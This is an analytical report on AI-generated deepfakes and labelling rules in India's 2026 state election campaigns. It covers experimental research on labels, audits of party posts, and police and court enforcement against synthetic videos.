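People can believe a label and still find the message convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. On average, the arguments raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95 per cent of those who got the AI label believed it, yet support rose about as much in that group as among participants who got no label. The difference was 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval -1.73 to 1.96), so a large effect is very unlikely.

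Other experiments have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. But Gallegos's team measured whether people changed their minds, which is a better test than asking them how persuasive a text seems. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which surveyed a representative sample of British adults, found that the label made content seem less accurate but also had no significant effect on support for a policy.

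These experiments used text, which the Commission's labelling rule does not cover. A warning probably matters far more for video, because a video of a politician taking a bribe is evidence only if it is real, while a reader can assess a written argument without knowing who wrote it.

Warning viewers that a particular video is fake has more effect than warning them about deepfakes in general, but less than it should. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a one-minute deepfake in which a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, admits taking a bribe. They also filmed a genuine version with an actor. In their second experiment, with 275 Americans, some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, while others read a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. The table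 shows the share of each group who judged the official guilty based on the video.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

Only 10.4 per cent of a comparison group, who watched the genuine video with noise covering the confession, reached the same verdict. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. In the first experiment, with 175 Americans, more than half of the participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty, so disbelief in the warning does not explain the remaining influence. Participants who saw the deepfake with a warning also rated him less suitable for public office than the comparison group did. A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain and a fake video of a vegan influencer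 confessing to eating meat, produced a similar pattern.

Each group in the second experiment had only 34 to 48 people. Participants also knew nothing about the official except what the researchers told them, and some may have judged the official as they would a character in a film, which could have exaggerated the effect. But PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes similar results from two experiments with real politicians, one in the United States with a fake speech by Nancy Pelosi and one in the Netherlands with a fake speech by the Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma. The videos damaged the politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised that the videos were fake.

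These results weaken the argument that a labelled deepfake of a rival misleads nobody and so needs no consent. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants read a clearer warning than "AI-Generated" before the video started, and most believed it, but many were still misled. The Commission would have good reason to treat a realistic deepfake implicating a rival in a crime as misleading, even if a label covers a tenth of the screen.

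### The cost to the party that labels

Labels can hurt the party that posts them. Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed advertisements for fictional candidates to more than 1,000 people before the 2024 American election. Participants rated candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their advertisements had AI disclaimers, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Yet supporters of both main American parties preferred disclaimers on any advertisement that used AI, even if the use was harmless.

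The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation found that a disclaimer made viewers more sceptical of an advertisement even when the advertisement contained no AI material, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimers do harm, but the result agrees with Brennen's and with the research on headlines.

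A party may therefore lose some trust by labelling its dubbed speeches and harmless animations, but it loses none by concealing its use of AI unless someone exposes it. This gives parties a reason not to comply. The loss of trust is probably smaller for cartoonish satire, because viewers can already see that AI made it. It would be largest for realistic material, where voters most need the label.

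### Fakes without labels

When some items carry labels, people may assume that the rest are genuine. Psychologists first described this "implied truth effect" in fact-checking, where readers found unmarked false stories more credible after platforms marked others as false. According to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

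The evidence for AI labels is mixed. In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw labels on AI images became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They also became slightly worse overall at telling true posts from false ones. Their average score fell from 0.47 to 0.41, on a scale where zero means guessing, and the drop only just reached statistical significance. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover to unlabelled headlines. Perhaps people expect photographs to be either real or fake, so they read more into a missing label on a picture than on a line of text.

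Even a small spillover could outweigh the benefit of labels in India, where most false material has involved no AI. Suppose voters see 100 false items, of which five are AI-generated, roughly the share in BOOM's fact checks of 2024, and all five are labelled. If a label makes people 2.8 percentage points more likely to reject each of those five, as in Höltervennhoff's experiment, the gain disappears once people become 0.15 points less likely to reject each of the other 95. AI's share of false material has grown since 2024, so it would now take a larger spillover to cancel the gain. If that share reached half, people would have to become 2.8 points less likely to reject each unlabelled item.

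That calculation assumes that every AI fake has a label, but platforms are far from labelling them all. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined posts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube about risky subjects such as war, migrants and politicians. Platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of the deepfakes that the study's experts identified. In India, labels are likely to be missing most often on unofficial supporter pages, which the Commission's labelling rule does not cover. If official accounts labelled all their AI content, an unlabelled fake on one of those pages might look more authentic by comparison.

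### Real recordings dismissed as fakes

Awareness of deepfakes also helps politicians who want to disown something they really said. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* uses the term "liar's dividend" for cases where people with an interest in discrediting a genuine video dismiss it as a deepfake. The client who asked Jadoun in 2024 for a fake copy of its candidate's real video was trying to create this kind of doubt.

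Clark and Lewandowsky's results for a genuine video give an idea of how well such a denial might work. When participants were falsely told that the video was a deepfake, the share who judged the official guilty fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. In the British experiment, a false warning reduced the share only from 83.3 to 78.9 per cent, and the change in participants' average rating of guilt was not significant. Both warnings appeared to come from the platform, and voters would surely be more suspicious of a denial from the politician in the video, although the politician's own supporters might gladly accept it.

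General warnings carry a similar risk. In the American experiment, reminding people that deepfakes exist made those who watched the genuine video less confident that the official was guilty, but not significantly more likely to call the video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings. Officials who want to educate voters would do better to warn them about a particular clip than to tell them that any video might be fake.

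Labels could in theory reduce the liar's dividend, because if every synthetic clip had one, a missing label would suggest that a recording was real. But as long as many fakes go unlabelled, a politician can dismiss a real recording by saying that opponents left the label off. It is also easy to discredit an opponent's genuine video by circulating a copy with an "AI-Generated" band added. In an experiment by Höltervennhoff's team, participants leaned towards disbelieving real photographs with false labels, but the effect was not statistically significant.

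### Indian voters and forwarded clips

Epstein's survey included Indians, but it measured how people understood the terms, not whether labels changed their beliefs or votes. The researchers used four languages, and Eastwood mentions English, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, so the Indian participants presumably answered in English. That would have excluded many voters in Tamil Nadu, Assam and West Bengal.

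Translation can change what a label means. Chinese speakers in the survey linked the word "artificial" with human involvement, whereas speakers of the other three languages linked it with automation. A Tamil or Bengali version of "Synthetic Content" could also be misunderstood. David Rand, one of the researchers, warned against assuming that labels that work in the United States will work elsewhere. The Commission could test its phrases cheaply by asking a few hundred speakers of each main language what the phrases mean to them.

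The Commission's label stays on a video when it is forwarded because it is part of the picture, whereas a platform's label is attached to the post and disappears when a user downloads the video and sends it on WhatsApp. Rijsbosch's team found that platforms also commonly strip the hidden provenance data from uploads, so the next service may have no such data to detect.

The experiments also did not reproduce the personal relationships on WhatsApp, where a clip often comes from a relative or a local party worker, and trust in that person may count for more than a label. Höltervennhoff's team blurred the names of the people who had supposedly posted the items, to avoid bias. Lockhart and Tessono's participants all used desktop computers, while most Indians watch on phones, where a small disclaimer would be even easier to miss. A label that covers a fixed share of the picture shrinks with the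 screen but remains prominent relative to the rest of the image.

The general pattern probably applies to India better than the exact figures do. It seems unlikely that Indian viewers are much better than Americans or Britons at ignoring a confession they know is fake. But strong party loyalty could change the size of the effects. Gallegos's team deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and Höltervennhoff's avoided clearly partisan posts, whereas Indian campaign videos are partisan by design. There is less evidence about voice notes, because these experiments labelled text, images and video, not recordings that open with a spoken notice.

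## AI material in the spring 2026 campaigns, and how much of it was labelled

Parties used AI in the five campaigns to promote their manifestos, praise their leaders and attack their opponents. In Assam and West Bengal, the BJP and pro-BJP accounts also posted many synthetic videos that portrayed Muslims as a threat. Most of the examples journalists collected had no label, but hardly anyone also counted the labelled posts, so the examples are limited evidence of how much AI material went unlabelled.

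### Outreach, manifestos and praise

In mid-April, a hologram of Joseph Vijay, the film star who founded the Tamil Nadu party Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK), addressed voters in the town of Kumbakonam. The local candidate, R. Vinoth, had approached a firm about using AI, and the firm suggested the projection, according to Khaleej Times' *Use of AI, deepfakes, holograms to woo voters raises concerns* (2026). Vinoth said people viewed Vijay's hologram "as though it is his real self".

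It is unclear whether the hologram needed a label. If the firm projected a recording of a real speech, it was not synthetic content. If AI generated the figure or the voice, the October 2025 advisory seems to apply, because it covers any synthetic video used for campaigning. The hologram would then have needed a label above the figure, filling a tenth of the display. The March 2026 announcement refers only to material shared on social media, so it would cover a clip of the event that the party posted later, but not the event itself.

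The DMK, which governed Tamil Nadu, launched a chatbot trained on its policy documents, according to the newsletter The Observation Post. The party also used AI tools to produce campaign material in local Tamil dialects for particular constituencies. In Puducherry, a humanoid robot called Nila went door to door. The chatbot's typed answers needed no label, although a wrong answer about the party's promises could also have misled a voter.

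An AI video of C. N. Annadurai, who founded the DMK and died in 1969, also circulated in Tamil Nadu. It reportedly sought support for TVK, which Vijay founded more than five decades after Annadurai's death, but The Observation Post describes it as DMK promotional material. A video promoting the DMK would be a tribute much like the 2024 avatars of Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa, whereas one promoting TVK would use the DMK's founder to help a rival party. The Commission's rules would probably have allowed either if it was labelled.

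Official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the DMK posted AI videos about their manifestos, welfare schemes and records in government, according to *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) by the Indian news site The Quint. One reel from the BJP's Assam unit celebrated the Charaideo Maidam, a burial site of the Ahom dynasty that became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2024. The Quint found no apparent misinformation in these videos, but it also found no disclosure that they were made with AI.

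### Fabricated clips of opponents

Gaurav Gogoi, the state leader of Congress and its candidate for chief minister, was the most frequent target in Assam. On 7 January the BJP's Assam unit posted an AI video of Gogoi in a Muslim prayer cap, meeting the head of Pakistan's army, Asim Munir. Around Republic Day, 26 January, it posted another of him reciting Pakistan's national anthem. The Quint's *Assam Polls See Spike in AI Hate Content* takes both examples from research by the Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD), an advocacy group in The Hague. According to Counterview's *Report on AI-weaponised disinformation and institutional failure in the 2026 Assam election* (2026), a cabinet minister's verified account also shared a video that presented Gogoi as a Pakistani agent. Six fabricated videos showed Gogoi's British wife, Elizabeth Colburn, who holds no public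 office.

Rupam Goswami, the BJP's spokesperson in Assam, denied posting AI-generated photos of Gogoi. "BJP does not stoop so low," he said in Bellingcat's March 2026 investigation, *How India’s Ruling Party is Using AI to Boost Hate Speech*. The denial is hard to reconcile with the January videos, unless Goswami meant only still photographs.

Some of these clips closely fit the Commission's clause on likeness, since some viewers might believe them. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that a label would have been a poor remedy.

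Some fakes hurt the BJP. In West Bengal, an AI image of liquor bottles and other litter near monuments spread with the claim that BJP workers from other states had left the mess after a Modi rally. The image was the only evidence for the claim, so a platform label identifying it as AI-generated would have given viewers little reason to believe the story.

Other clips mixed real and synthetic material. After the Commission announced that it would deploy 240,000 members of the central police forces in West Bengal, Instagram users posted a manipulated scene of Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister, telling an official that "the situation is going out of hand". They cut it together with footage of security convoys. The real deployment made the invented remark more believable.

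The Kerala examples that The Quint collected were much sillier, including one in which Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu competed in the state's election. Other material was more serious, and police in Kerala opened a case over a deepfake during the campaign.

In Assam, politicians also argued over whether AI had been used at all, a question that labelling rules cannot settle. Congress displayed what it said were foreign passports belonging to the wife of Himanta Biswa Sarma, the state's chief minister. Sarma replied that Congress had manipulated them with AI tools and photo editing software, The Statesman reports. According to The Sentinel's *AI-Driven Disinformation Enters Assam's Election Battlefield for the First Time* (2026), each side accused the other of using AI to generate or alter images.

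### Communal videos in Assam and West Bengal

In February, the BJP's Assam unit posted the most notorious AI video of the period, which showed Sarma shooting at pictures of men in skullcaps, one of them Gogoi, with captions such as "Foreigner-free Assam". Scroll's *Ahead of Assam polls, AI-generated disinformation targeted Muslims, state Congress chief* reports that the makers combined apparently real footage of Sarma handling rifles with AI-generated images of the targets. The video drew more than a million views within hours, and the party deleted it after an outcry.

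According to Hazarika in *ECI warns against AI in poll campaign*, the BJP then removed a member of its social media team. But on 12 March Sarma told a television interviewer that the video "was correct", except that it should have identified the men as Bangladeshis, so the deletion hardly reflected a change of view. In September 2025 the same unit had posted "Assam Without BJP", an AI montage showing Muslims taking over tea estates and airports. BOOM reports that this video came down after the Supreme Court issued notices to X and the party's account, though other versions stayed up.

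*AI videos, fear, and communal polarization* (Ali, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site Alt News, describes about ten such videos in West Bengal, most of them from official BJP accounts. In one, an AI-generated Firhad Hakim, the mayor of Kolkata, announces "mini Pakistan" clusters across the state after a victory for the governing Trinamool Congress (TMC). Crowds then cross a barbed-wire border and riot in the city. In another, posted on 10 April, a woman presses the TMC button on a voting machine and finds her sari replaced by a hijab. The BJP's youth wing had posted a video on 10 March showing Banerjee as an "Evil Queen" from Bengali folk tales who replaced Bengali food, dress and words with Muslim ones.

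The rules treat these videos differently, although their message is much the same. The Hakim video shows a deepfake of a real politician, so the clause on likeness may forbid it, and the platform must label it if it looks realistic. The sari video is obviously a fantasy, so probably only the party has to label it.

SFLC.in's *BJP West Bengal 2/04/2026* (2026) describes a video of 2 April that opens with AI scenes of a Hindu family at worship, then shifts to real footage of riots at protests against a law on Muslim endowments. Ali describes both parts as AI-generated, including the scenes of men setting homes on fire at night. If SFLC.in is right, a single "AI-Generated" label across the top would be accurate for the peaceful scenes but misleading for the violent ones, and viewers might dismiss real riots as invented. Labelling only the AI scenes would be better, but the Commission does not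 ask parties in its advisory to mark which parts of a video are synthetic.

Smaller alterations raise a similar problem. In December 2025 a mob in Bangladesh killed Dipu Das, a Hindu garment worker. Days later, the BJP's Assam unit posted a picture of his face with tears added by AI, under the words "Save Hindus". The label "Digitally Enhanced" would have been permitted, but it would not have told viewers that the tears were false.

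Labels would have done little to reduce the hostility in any of this material. Joyojeet Pal, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, told Bellingcat that Indian politicians had stopped caring whether such visuals looked real, because voters respond to a narrative they already believe. The "Evil Queen" video can affect viewers who share the fear behind it even if they know it is not a recording.

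### The Quint's audit

The Quint's fact-checking team, WebQoof, searched social media by keyword and found about 19 AI-generated videos from January to April 2026 connected with the elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal. None had a label from the user who posted it or from the platform. Several came from official BJP, Congress and DMK accounts, and The Quint called the parties' failure to label their posts a direct violation of the Commission's guidelines.

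The team's 19 unlabelled examples do not show how often parties complied, because the team did not draw a random sample and gave no total for the AI videos in circulation. It may also have set out to find unlabelled material, since the article's summary refers to visuals "that were not labelled". If so, its count would include no labelled videos, however many the parties had posted.

Many of the examples also came from people whom the Commission's rule does not bind. Instagram pages such as assam.stories and politicspecharcha_ posted clips mocking Gogoi and Rahul Gandhi, and other users made memes. Platforms did not have to label realistic content from such users until 20 February.

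Some items also predated the Commission's announcement of 15 March. The October 2025 advisory was already in force, but the Commission had issued it for general elections and by-elections, so a party could argue that it did not cover a post in January, when no election had been called in its state. The Quint does not sort the 19 videos by date and type of account, so it is impossible to say how many were clear breaches.

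The audit does show that three large parties posted AI videos on their own accounts without labels. The manifesto videos are the most telling, since they were harmless and the parties had nothing to hide. They also probably date from the campaign itself, when parties publish manifestos. The parties may have feared the loss of trust that experiments have found when advertisements carry disclaimers, but it is at least as likely that nobody thought the label mattered. Aman Wadud, a Congress spokesperson, told Bellingcat that some of the party's videos were obviously made with AI and that there was no intention to mislead, but the Commission's rule has no exception for either reason.

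### The Assam study

DAHRD published a much larger study two days before Assam voted on 9 April. Its researchers monitored 273 accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X and studied 2,462 posts from November 2025 to early April 2026, according to The Observer Post (2026). They judged 432 posts on Facebook and Instagram to be AI-generated. These posts had 45.4 million views. Thirty-one deepfakes targeted Gogoi.

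The researchers used a checklist of 13 signals to rate how likely each post was to be AI-generated. The 432 posts are those they rated "Very Likely" or "Likely", according to The Federal's *Assam election saw industrial-scale AI disinformation campaign* (2026). Counterview overstated the finding by calling them "432 confirmed AI-generated posts". Rizwan (2026), in *The Reel Election*, mentions visible flaws in the posts, such as unnatural lip movements, overly smooth faces and inconsistent lighting. Reviewers who rely on such flaws will miss the best fakes and may occasionally mistake a heavily filtered real video for a synthetic one.

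The 432 posts were 17.5 per cent of those studied, not of all political posts in Assam. Another count by the same foundation, reported by The Quint, found that 158 of 8,635 posts over roughly three months, or 1.8 per cent, were AI-generated. Those 158 posts had about 1.4 million views. Both counts included 31 items about Gogoi. The share of AI posts evidently depended heavily on which accounts and posts the researchers included.

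One Instagram account, Politooons, received 40.2 million of the 45.4 million views. Its 102 posts averaged about 394,000 views each, compared with about 16,000 for the other 330 posts. The account promoted Sarma and themes close to the BJP's, and DAHRD describes it as a coordinated operation rather than an individual creator. Limiting this account would have reduced the reach of AI propaganda in Assam more than limiting the official party pages, but the Commission's labelling rule covers it only if it belongs to a party or a campaigner.

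Two of the study's other figures need caution. The 273 accounts had a total of 407 million followers, but this counts people once for each account they follow, and many of them must live outside Assam. Rizwan also reports more than 100,000 likes for all 432 posts but 4.57 million for Politooons alone. These figures cannot both describe the same posts. The larger one may include likes on posts outside the study.

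DAHRD describes the accounts as a "six-tier" system in which pages linked to Sarma and the BJP supplied themes that supporters, friendly media and anonymous AI creators then repeated. As evidence of coordination, it cites the fact that the same videos appeared on several accounts within hours, but supporters who follow each other and repost what they like could also produce this pattern. The case for the party's involvement is stronger where official accounts posted the fakes themselves.

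Much of the material appeared before the campaign. The researchers counted 70 AI posts in January, 58 in February and 18 in March, and the Model Code took effect in mid-March. If parties took the duty to label seriously only once an election was announced, it would have come too late for most of these posts.

The study is also weak evidence on labels. Scroll reports DAHRD's finding that platforms applied no AI labels to the content. Rizwan writes that most posts carried no disclosure, but that 64 on Facebook and 108 on Instagram remained unlabelled. That is 172, or 40 per cent of the 432, and the status of the other 260 is uncertain. Most accounts in the study were also not official party accounts.

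Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy, formerly The London Story, investigates human rights abuses and campaigns against them, with a focus on India. It describes the Assam campaign as part of a wider effort to exclude Muslims and calls the state "the laboratory" for the rest of the country. It also alleged that 119 breaches of the Model Code went unpunished. Given these aims, the group has a reason to scrutinise the BJP more closely than its rivals, so the study is a poor guide to how the parties compare. Its examples may still be accurate, since The Quint and Bellingcat independently describe similar videos and the BJP deleted the best-known one. The news reports on the study include no reply from the party, and Goswami's denial about Gogoi was a response to Bellingcat rather than to the study.

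### Labels on official party accounts

Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, has the best figures on labelling because it started with nearly all the visual posts on a fixed set of official accounts. It examined the photos and videos that four state party units posted on Facebook, Instagram and X in December 2025. It left out posts without an overt political message, such as holiday greetings, and counted each item once even if it appeared on several platforms.

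| Official accounts | Posts | Apparently AI-generated | Labelled "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BJP, Assam | 202 | 28 (13.9%) | 0 |
| Congress, Assam | 194 | 41 (21.1%) | 5 |
| BJP, West Bengal | 297 | 14 (4.7%) | 0 |
| TMC, West Bengal | 357 | 15 (4.2%) | 0 |

Five of the 98 apparently synthetic posts had a label. All five came from Congress, which labelled roughly one in eight of its AI posts. Congress also used AI more often than the BJP did in Assam.

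The true labelling rate was probably even lower. Bellingcat's researchers counted only posts with obvious signs of AI, such as unnaturally smooth textures or several people with the same face. They could easily have missed realistic posts that had no label, but probably not posts marked "AI-generated". Bellingcat also does not give the size of the five labels, so some may have been smaller than the 10 per cent that the Commission required.

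These figures describe December, three months before the elections were announced. Parties may have labelled more in the spring, when the Commission had reminded them and officials were watching. The Quint's examples suggest that at least some official accounts did not, but they cannot show whether the rate rose from 5 per cent to 10 or even 50. Ali's article examines the content of posts from official BJP accounts in late March and April, when the duty clearly applied, but does not report whether they were labelled. The compliance rate for the campaign is therefore unknown. Repeating Bellingcat's count for the weeks after 15 March could still provide an estimate, if the parties have not deleted the posts.

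Bellingcat found 194 BJP posts that appeared to meet the United Nations' definition of hate speech, but only 31 of them contained obvious AI imagery. The other 163 would not have needed a label unless they contained AI material that Bellingcat had missed. None of the AI posts from Congress or the TMC appeared to meet the definition.

### Effects on votes

The BJP won West Bengal (BOOM, *Assembly Polls 2026*, 2026), but its win does not show that its AI videos worked. Only about one in 20 of the party's West Bengal posts in December had obvious AI imagery, and its leaders made the same claims about "infiltrators" in speeches and interviews. Voting was also strongly divided by religion long before these videos. Ali reports that the TMC won 75 per cent of the Muslim vote in the previous Assembly election and the BJP about 7 per cent.

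The 45.4 million views amount to fewer than two per registered voter in Assam over about five months. The Federal equates four million people with a sixth of the state's registered voters, which implies an electorate of about 24 million. Politooons posted in Hindi as well as Assamese, so many of its viewers probably lived outside the state. However, the count excludes WhatsApp, where people may have watched the same clips many more times.

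Small average exposure could still matter in close constituencies, or if views of the clips were concentrated among undecided voters. The experiments with fake speeches by Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma make it plausible that the clips did some damage to Gogoi's reputation, even among people who knew they were fake. But since at least July 2025, voters in Assam had also heard Sarma accuse Gogoi of acting on Pakistan's behalf, and it would be hard to separate the effect of a video from that of the speeches it illustrated. A survey asking voters which clips they had seen would not be enough to separate them, because people who already disliked Gogoi were more likely to follow the accounts that posted the clips.

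## How the rules were enforced between March and May 2026

On 19 April, with Tamil Nadu and West Bengal still to vote, the Election Commission of India announced that officials had "identified and acted upon" more than 11,000 social media posts and web addresses since 15 March. That is about 300 a day across the five elections. The Commission gave the figure in a press note that also reminded parties to label AI material, and some newspapers conflated the two subjects, as in Telangana Today's *11,000 posts removed as ECI flags AI-generated election content* (2026).

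The Commission's figure of 11,000 covers posts that led to any of several actions, including removal, FIRs, clarifications and rebuttals. Some of these posts may have stayed online, since a rebuttal does not take a post down. The posts were breaches of the Model Code, threats to law and order, or "false narratives against polling process or machinery", so a typed rumour about polling hours would count. The Commission did not report how many were AI-generated, and it gave no breakdown by state, platform, party or type of action.

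The count also ends four days before voting in Tamil Nadu and in just over half of West Bengal's constituencies. It therefore leaves out the silence period there, when people depicted in a fake have the least time to respond.

In the same note, the Commission reported 323,099 complaints through the cVIGIL app, about 96 per cent of them resolved within the promised 100 minutes. These complaints cover every kind of Code violation, and the Commission did not state how many proved correct. A complaint presumably also counts as resolved when a squad arrives and finds nothing, so the 96 per cent figure measures speed and does not show how officials dealt with AI videos.

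### The BJP seal and the Kerala notices

The best-documented enforcement of the spring was in Kerala. It began when officials sent parties a genuine 2019 letter with a BJP seal on it. Scroll reports that the BJP had asked the chief electoral officer's office about the rules on publishing candidates' criminal records and enclosed a photocopy of the letter bearing its own seal. Officials overlooked the seal and forwarded the copy to the other parties. The explanation is embarrassing but believable. The Communist Party of India (Marxist), or CPI(M), which led Kerala's government, questioned whether the BJP and the chief electoral officer had dropped "all pretences".

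By 25 March, Kerala's cyber police, who worked under the Commission during the election, had sent notices to 560 accounts and pages over posts of the letter, according to IANS's *EC circular row intensifies in Kerala as police crack down*. The recipients reportedly included Mahua Moitra, a Trinamool Congress (TMC) member of Parliament. Kerala Kaumudi's *Defamatory video targeting Prime Minister Narendra Modi and CEC* (2026), published a day or two later, reports 419 removed posts "against the Election Commission".

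| Platform | Accounts and pages notified | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 200 | 320 |
| Instagram | 90 | 59 |
| X | 270 | 40 |

The two columns come from different reports and measure different things, but X removed far less than Meta did. If the Commission's later total of 11,000 includes these 419 removals, they make up nearly 4 per cent of it. Most of the 419 presumably concerned a real document that the Commission's own officials had distributed, rather than deepfakes.

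X forwarded the notices to the users concerned and at first left the posts up, according to The Wire (2026), although News Arena India reports that the police had warned X it could lose its legal protection. X may have had a legal reason to hesitate, because an inspector signed the notice that The Wire describes, and the IT Rules require a deputy inspector general, who is several ranks higher. The inspector may have been passing on a senior officer's decision. If not, the notice was arguably defective and the three-hour period never began.

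X had already challenged the government's use of section 79 of the Information Technology Act to demand removals, and the Karnataka High Court ruled against it in autumn 2025. X then announced an appeal to the Supreme Court, according to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025).

### The AI video and the police case

At 12.50 pm on 25 March, an X account called Laxmi N Raju posted a 77-second AI-generated video of Modi and Gyanesh Kumar, the Chief Election Commissioner. The video referred to the row over the seal. Kerala Kaumudi reports that the police, on the Commission's instructions, gave X three hours to remove it and that X did not comply. Late that night the cyber crime police in Thiruvananthapuram, Kerala's capital, registered a case on a police inspector's complaint, with the account as the first accused and X's parent company as the second.

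The police opened a criminal case less than twelve hours after the account posted the video, but they could not make X take it down. According to The Wire, the video still appeared to be online on the evening of 26 March, more than a day after it was posted.

PTI's *Case Registered Against X Platform Over 'Defamatory' AI Video Against PM, ECI* (2026) lists the offences in the FIR as forgery, insult intended to provoke a breach of the peace, statements likely to cause public mischief, undue influence or personation at an election, and identity theft. The police publicly called the video "defamatory", but the list includes neither defamation nor any offence related to labelling. The Commission's labelling duty applies to parties and their campaigners, and no news report connects the account with a party.

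According to the FIR, the account posted the video "with the intention of causing riots in society". That intention will be difficult to prove against the person who posted the video, and harder to prove against X, which left it online. The identity theft charge also looks strained, since the section was written for the dishonest use of things like passwords and electronic signatures. The police presumably regard a face or a voice as a similar means of identification.

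The Wire reports that X did not immediately respond. There appears to be no public record of a later statement from the company about the case, or of a court hearing in it.

Pinarayi Vijayan, Kerala's chief minister and a CPI(M) leader, attacked the police action on 26 March, saying that it showed "intolerance towards criticism" and that the police were no longer under the state government's control. The Wire presents these remarks as a response to the case against X. However, PTI's *Police action on EC orders on BJP seal issue shows intolerance* (2026) links them to the posts sharing the letter, and Onmanorama's *Pinarayi Vijayan targets ECI over ‘BJP seal’ row, slams police action* (2026) also ties the criticism to the letter, so Vijayan probably did not mean to defend the AI video.

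Vijayan's own government had a poor record on the same point. In December 2025, before the Model Code applied, Kerala police took a Congress leader, N. Subramanian, into custody for sharing an allegedly AI-generated photograph. The Hitavada's *Cong leader held for sharing AI image depicting Kerala CM* (2025) reports that the photograph showed Vijayan with a man accused in a case about gold from the Sabarimala temple. Officers released Subramanian after giving him a notice to appear for questioning. The police answered to Vijayan's government in December and to the Commission in March, and both times they pursued someone who had embarrassed the body in charge of them. Police in three places had acted similarly during the 2024 general election.

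Meta also blocked Indian users from seeing part of an interview with V.D. Satheesan, the leader of the opposition in Kerala, after receiving a notice from the Kerala police. Rathan Kelkar, the chief electoral officer, called this "accidental" on 27 March and said that the police had asked only for the removal of abusive comments under the video, according to South First's *‘Accidental’ takedown, lingering questions* (2026). Kelkar's office and the police then asked Meta to restore the blocked part. Either the notice was badly worded or Meta applied it too broadly, but outsiders cannot tell which without the text of the notice.

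### Satire and deception

The police said they acted against the AI video because it could mislead the public, undermine the credibility of constitutional bodies and harm the conduct of free and fair elections. Only the first reason is about deception. An accurate news report on the seal would also have undermined the Commission's credibility, and a day earlier the police had complained that posts of the genuine letter insulted the Commission. Damage to credibility therefore cannot be used to distinguish satire from deceit.

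The news reports do not describe the video closely or mention whether it had a label, so it is unclear whether it could have misled anyone. If it was a realistic scene of Modi instructing Kumar to help the BJP win Kerala, some viewers would have found it believable, since many had just seen a real Commission letter with a BJP seal. The police would then have had a strong case for quick removal, 15 days before the vote. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that a label might not have been enough to prevent viewers from being misled.

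But suppose the two men were dancing around a giant rubber stamp. Nobody would take that for a recording, and the joke would be a comment on a mistake the Commission had admitted. The IT Rules' ban on deceptive depictions would cover the first video but not this one. The police described the clip as "misleading and defamatory", a phrase an official could apply to either video. The police could have answered most of the doubts by identifying the false statement they thought viewers would believe.

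In the same weeks, the central government was blocking satire of Modi under a different legal power, without the Commission's involvement. Prateek Sharma runs Dr Nimo Yadav, a satirical X account with about 1.36 million followers. On 19 March, Sharma learned that the IT ministry had ordered X to block the account in India under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, according to the Delhi High Court (2026). One of his posts read "Elect a clown, expect a circus", which readers would be unlikely to take as a statement of fact. Counsel for the government told the court that the posts portrayed Modi in "bad taste", the American broadcaster NPR reported (Khandekar, 2026).

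The ministry had ordered X on 18 March to block 12 accounts within one hour, and the dates suggest that Sharma's was among them. X obeyed, then objected in writing that the orders were "not proportionate", according to Scroll's *X tells Centre orders to block 12 accounts are ‘excessive and disproportionate’*. A week later it left the Kerala video up, probably because the legal risk was lower. A platform that disobeys an order under section 69A commits an offence punishable by imprisonment, whereas one that ignores a police notice under section 79 risks losing only its safe harbour.

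On 6 April the Delhi High Court told X to restore Sharma's account but kept the posts named in the order blocked. The Kerala High Court took a similar approach on 31 July in the unrelated case of N. Madhavan Kutty, a journalist whose Facebook account Meta had kept blocked since November 2025 at the request of Kerala police. Bar and Bench's *Social media account can't be blocked because some posts are objectionable* reports the judge's preliminary view that the authorities had exceeded their powers and should have identified particular posts instead of blocking the whole account.

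These orders protect users from losing everything they have published because of a few posts, but they came too slowly to help much during a campaign. Sharma waited 18 days, and the campaign in Kerala lasted 25. Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer in New Delhi, told Khandekar that the chance of winning relief in court within three hours was "0.00%". Both courts left open the harder question of when a joke about a politician becomes unlawful.

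### Tamil Nadu, Assam and West Bengal

Officials have not published any case that could show whether parties in Tamil Nadu met Archana Patnaik's three-hour limit for their accounts. Such a case would have to include a misleading post on a party account, the time it was reported and the time it was removed.

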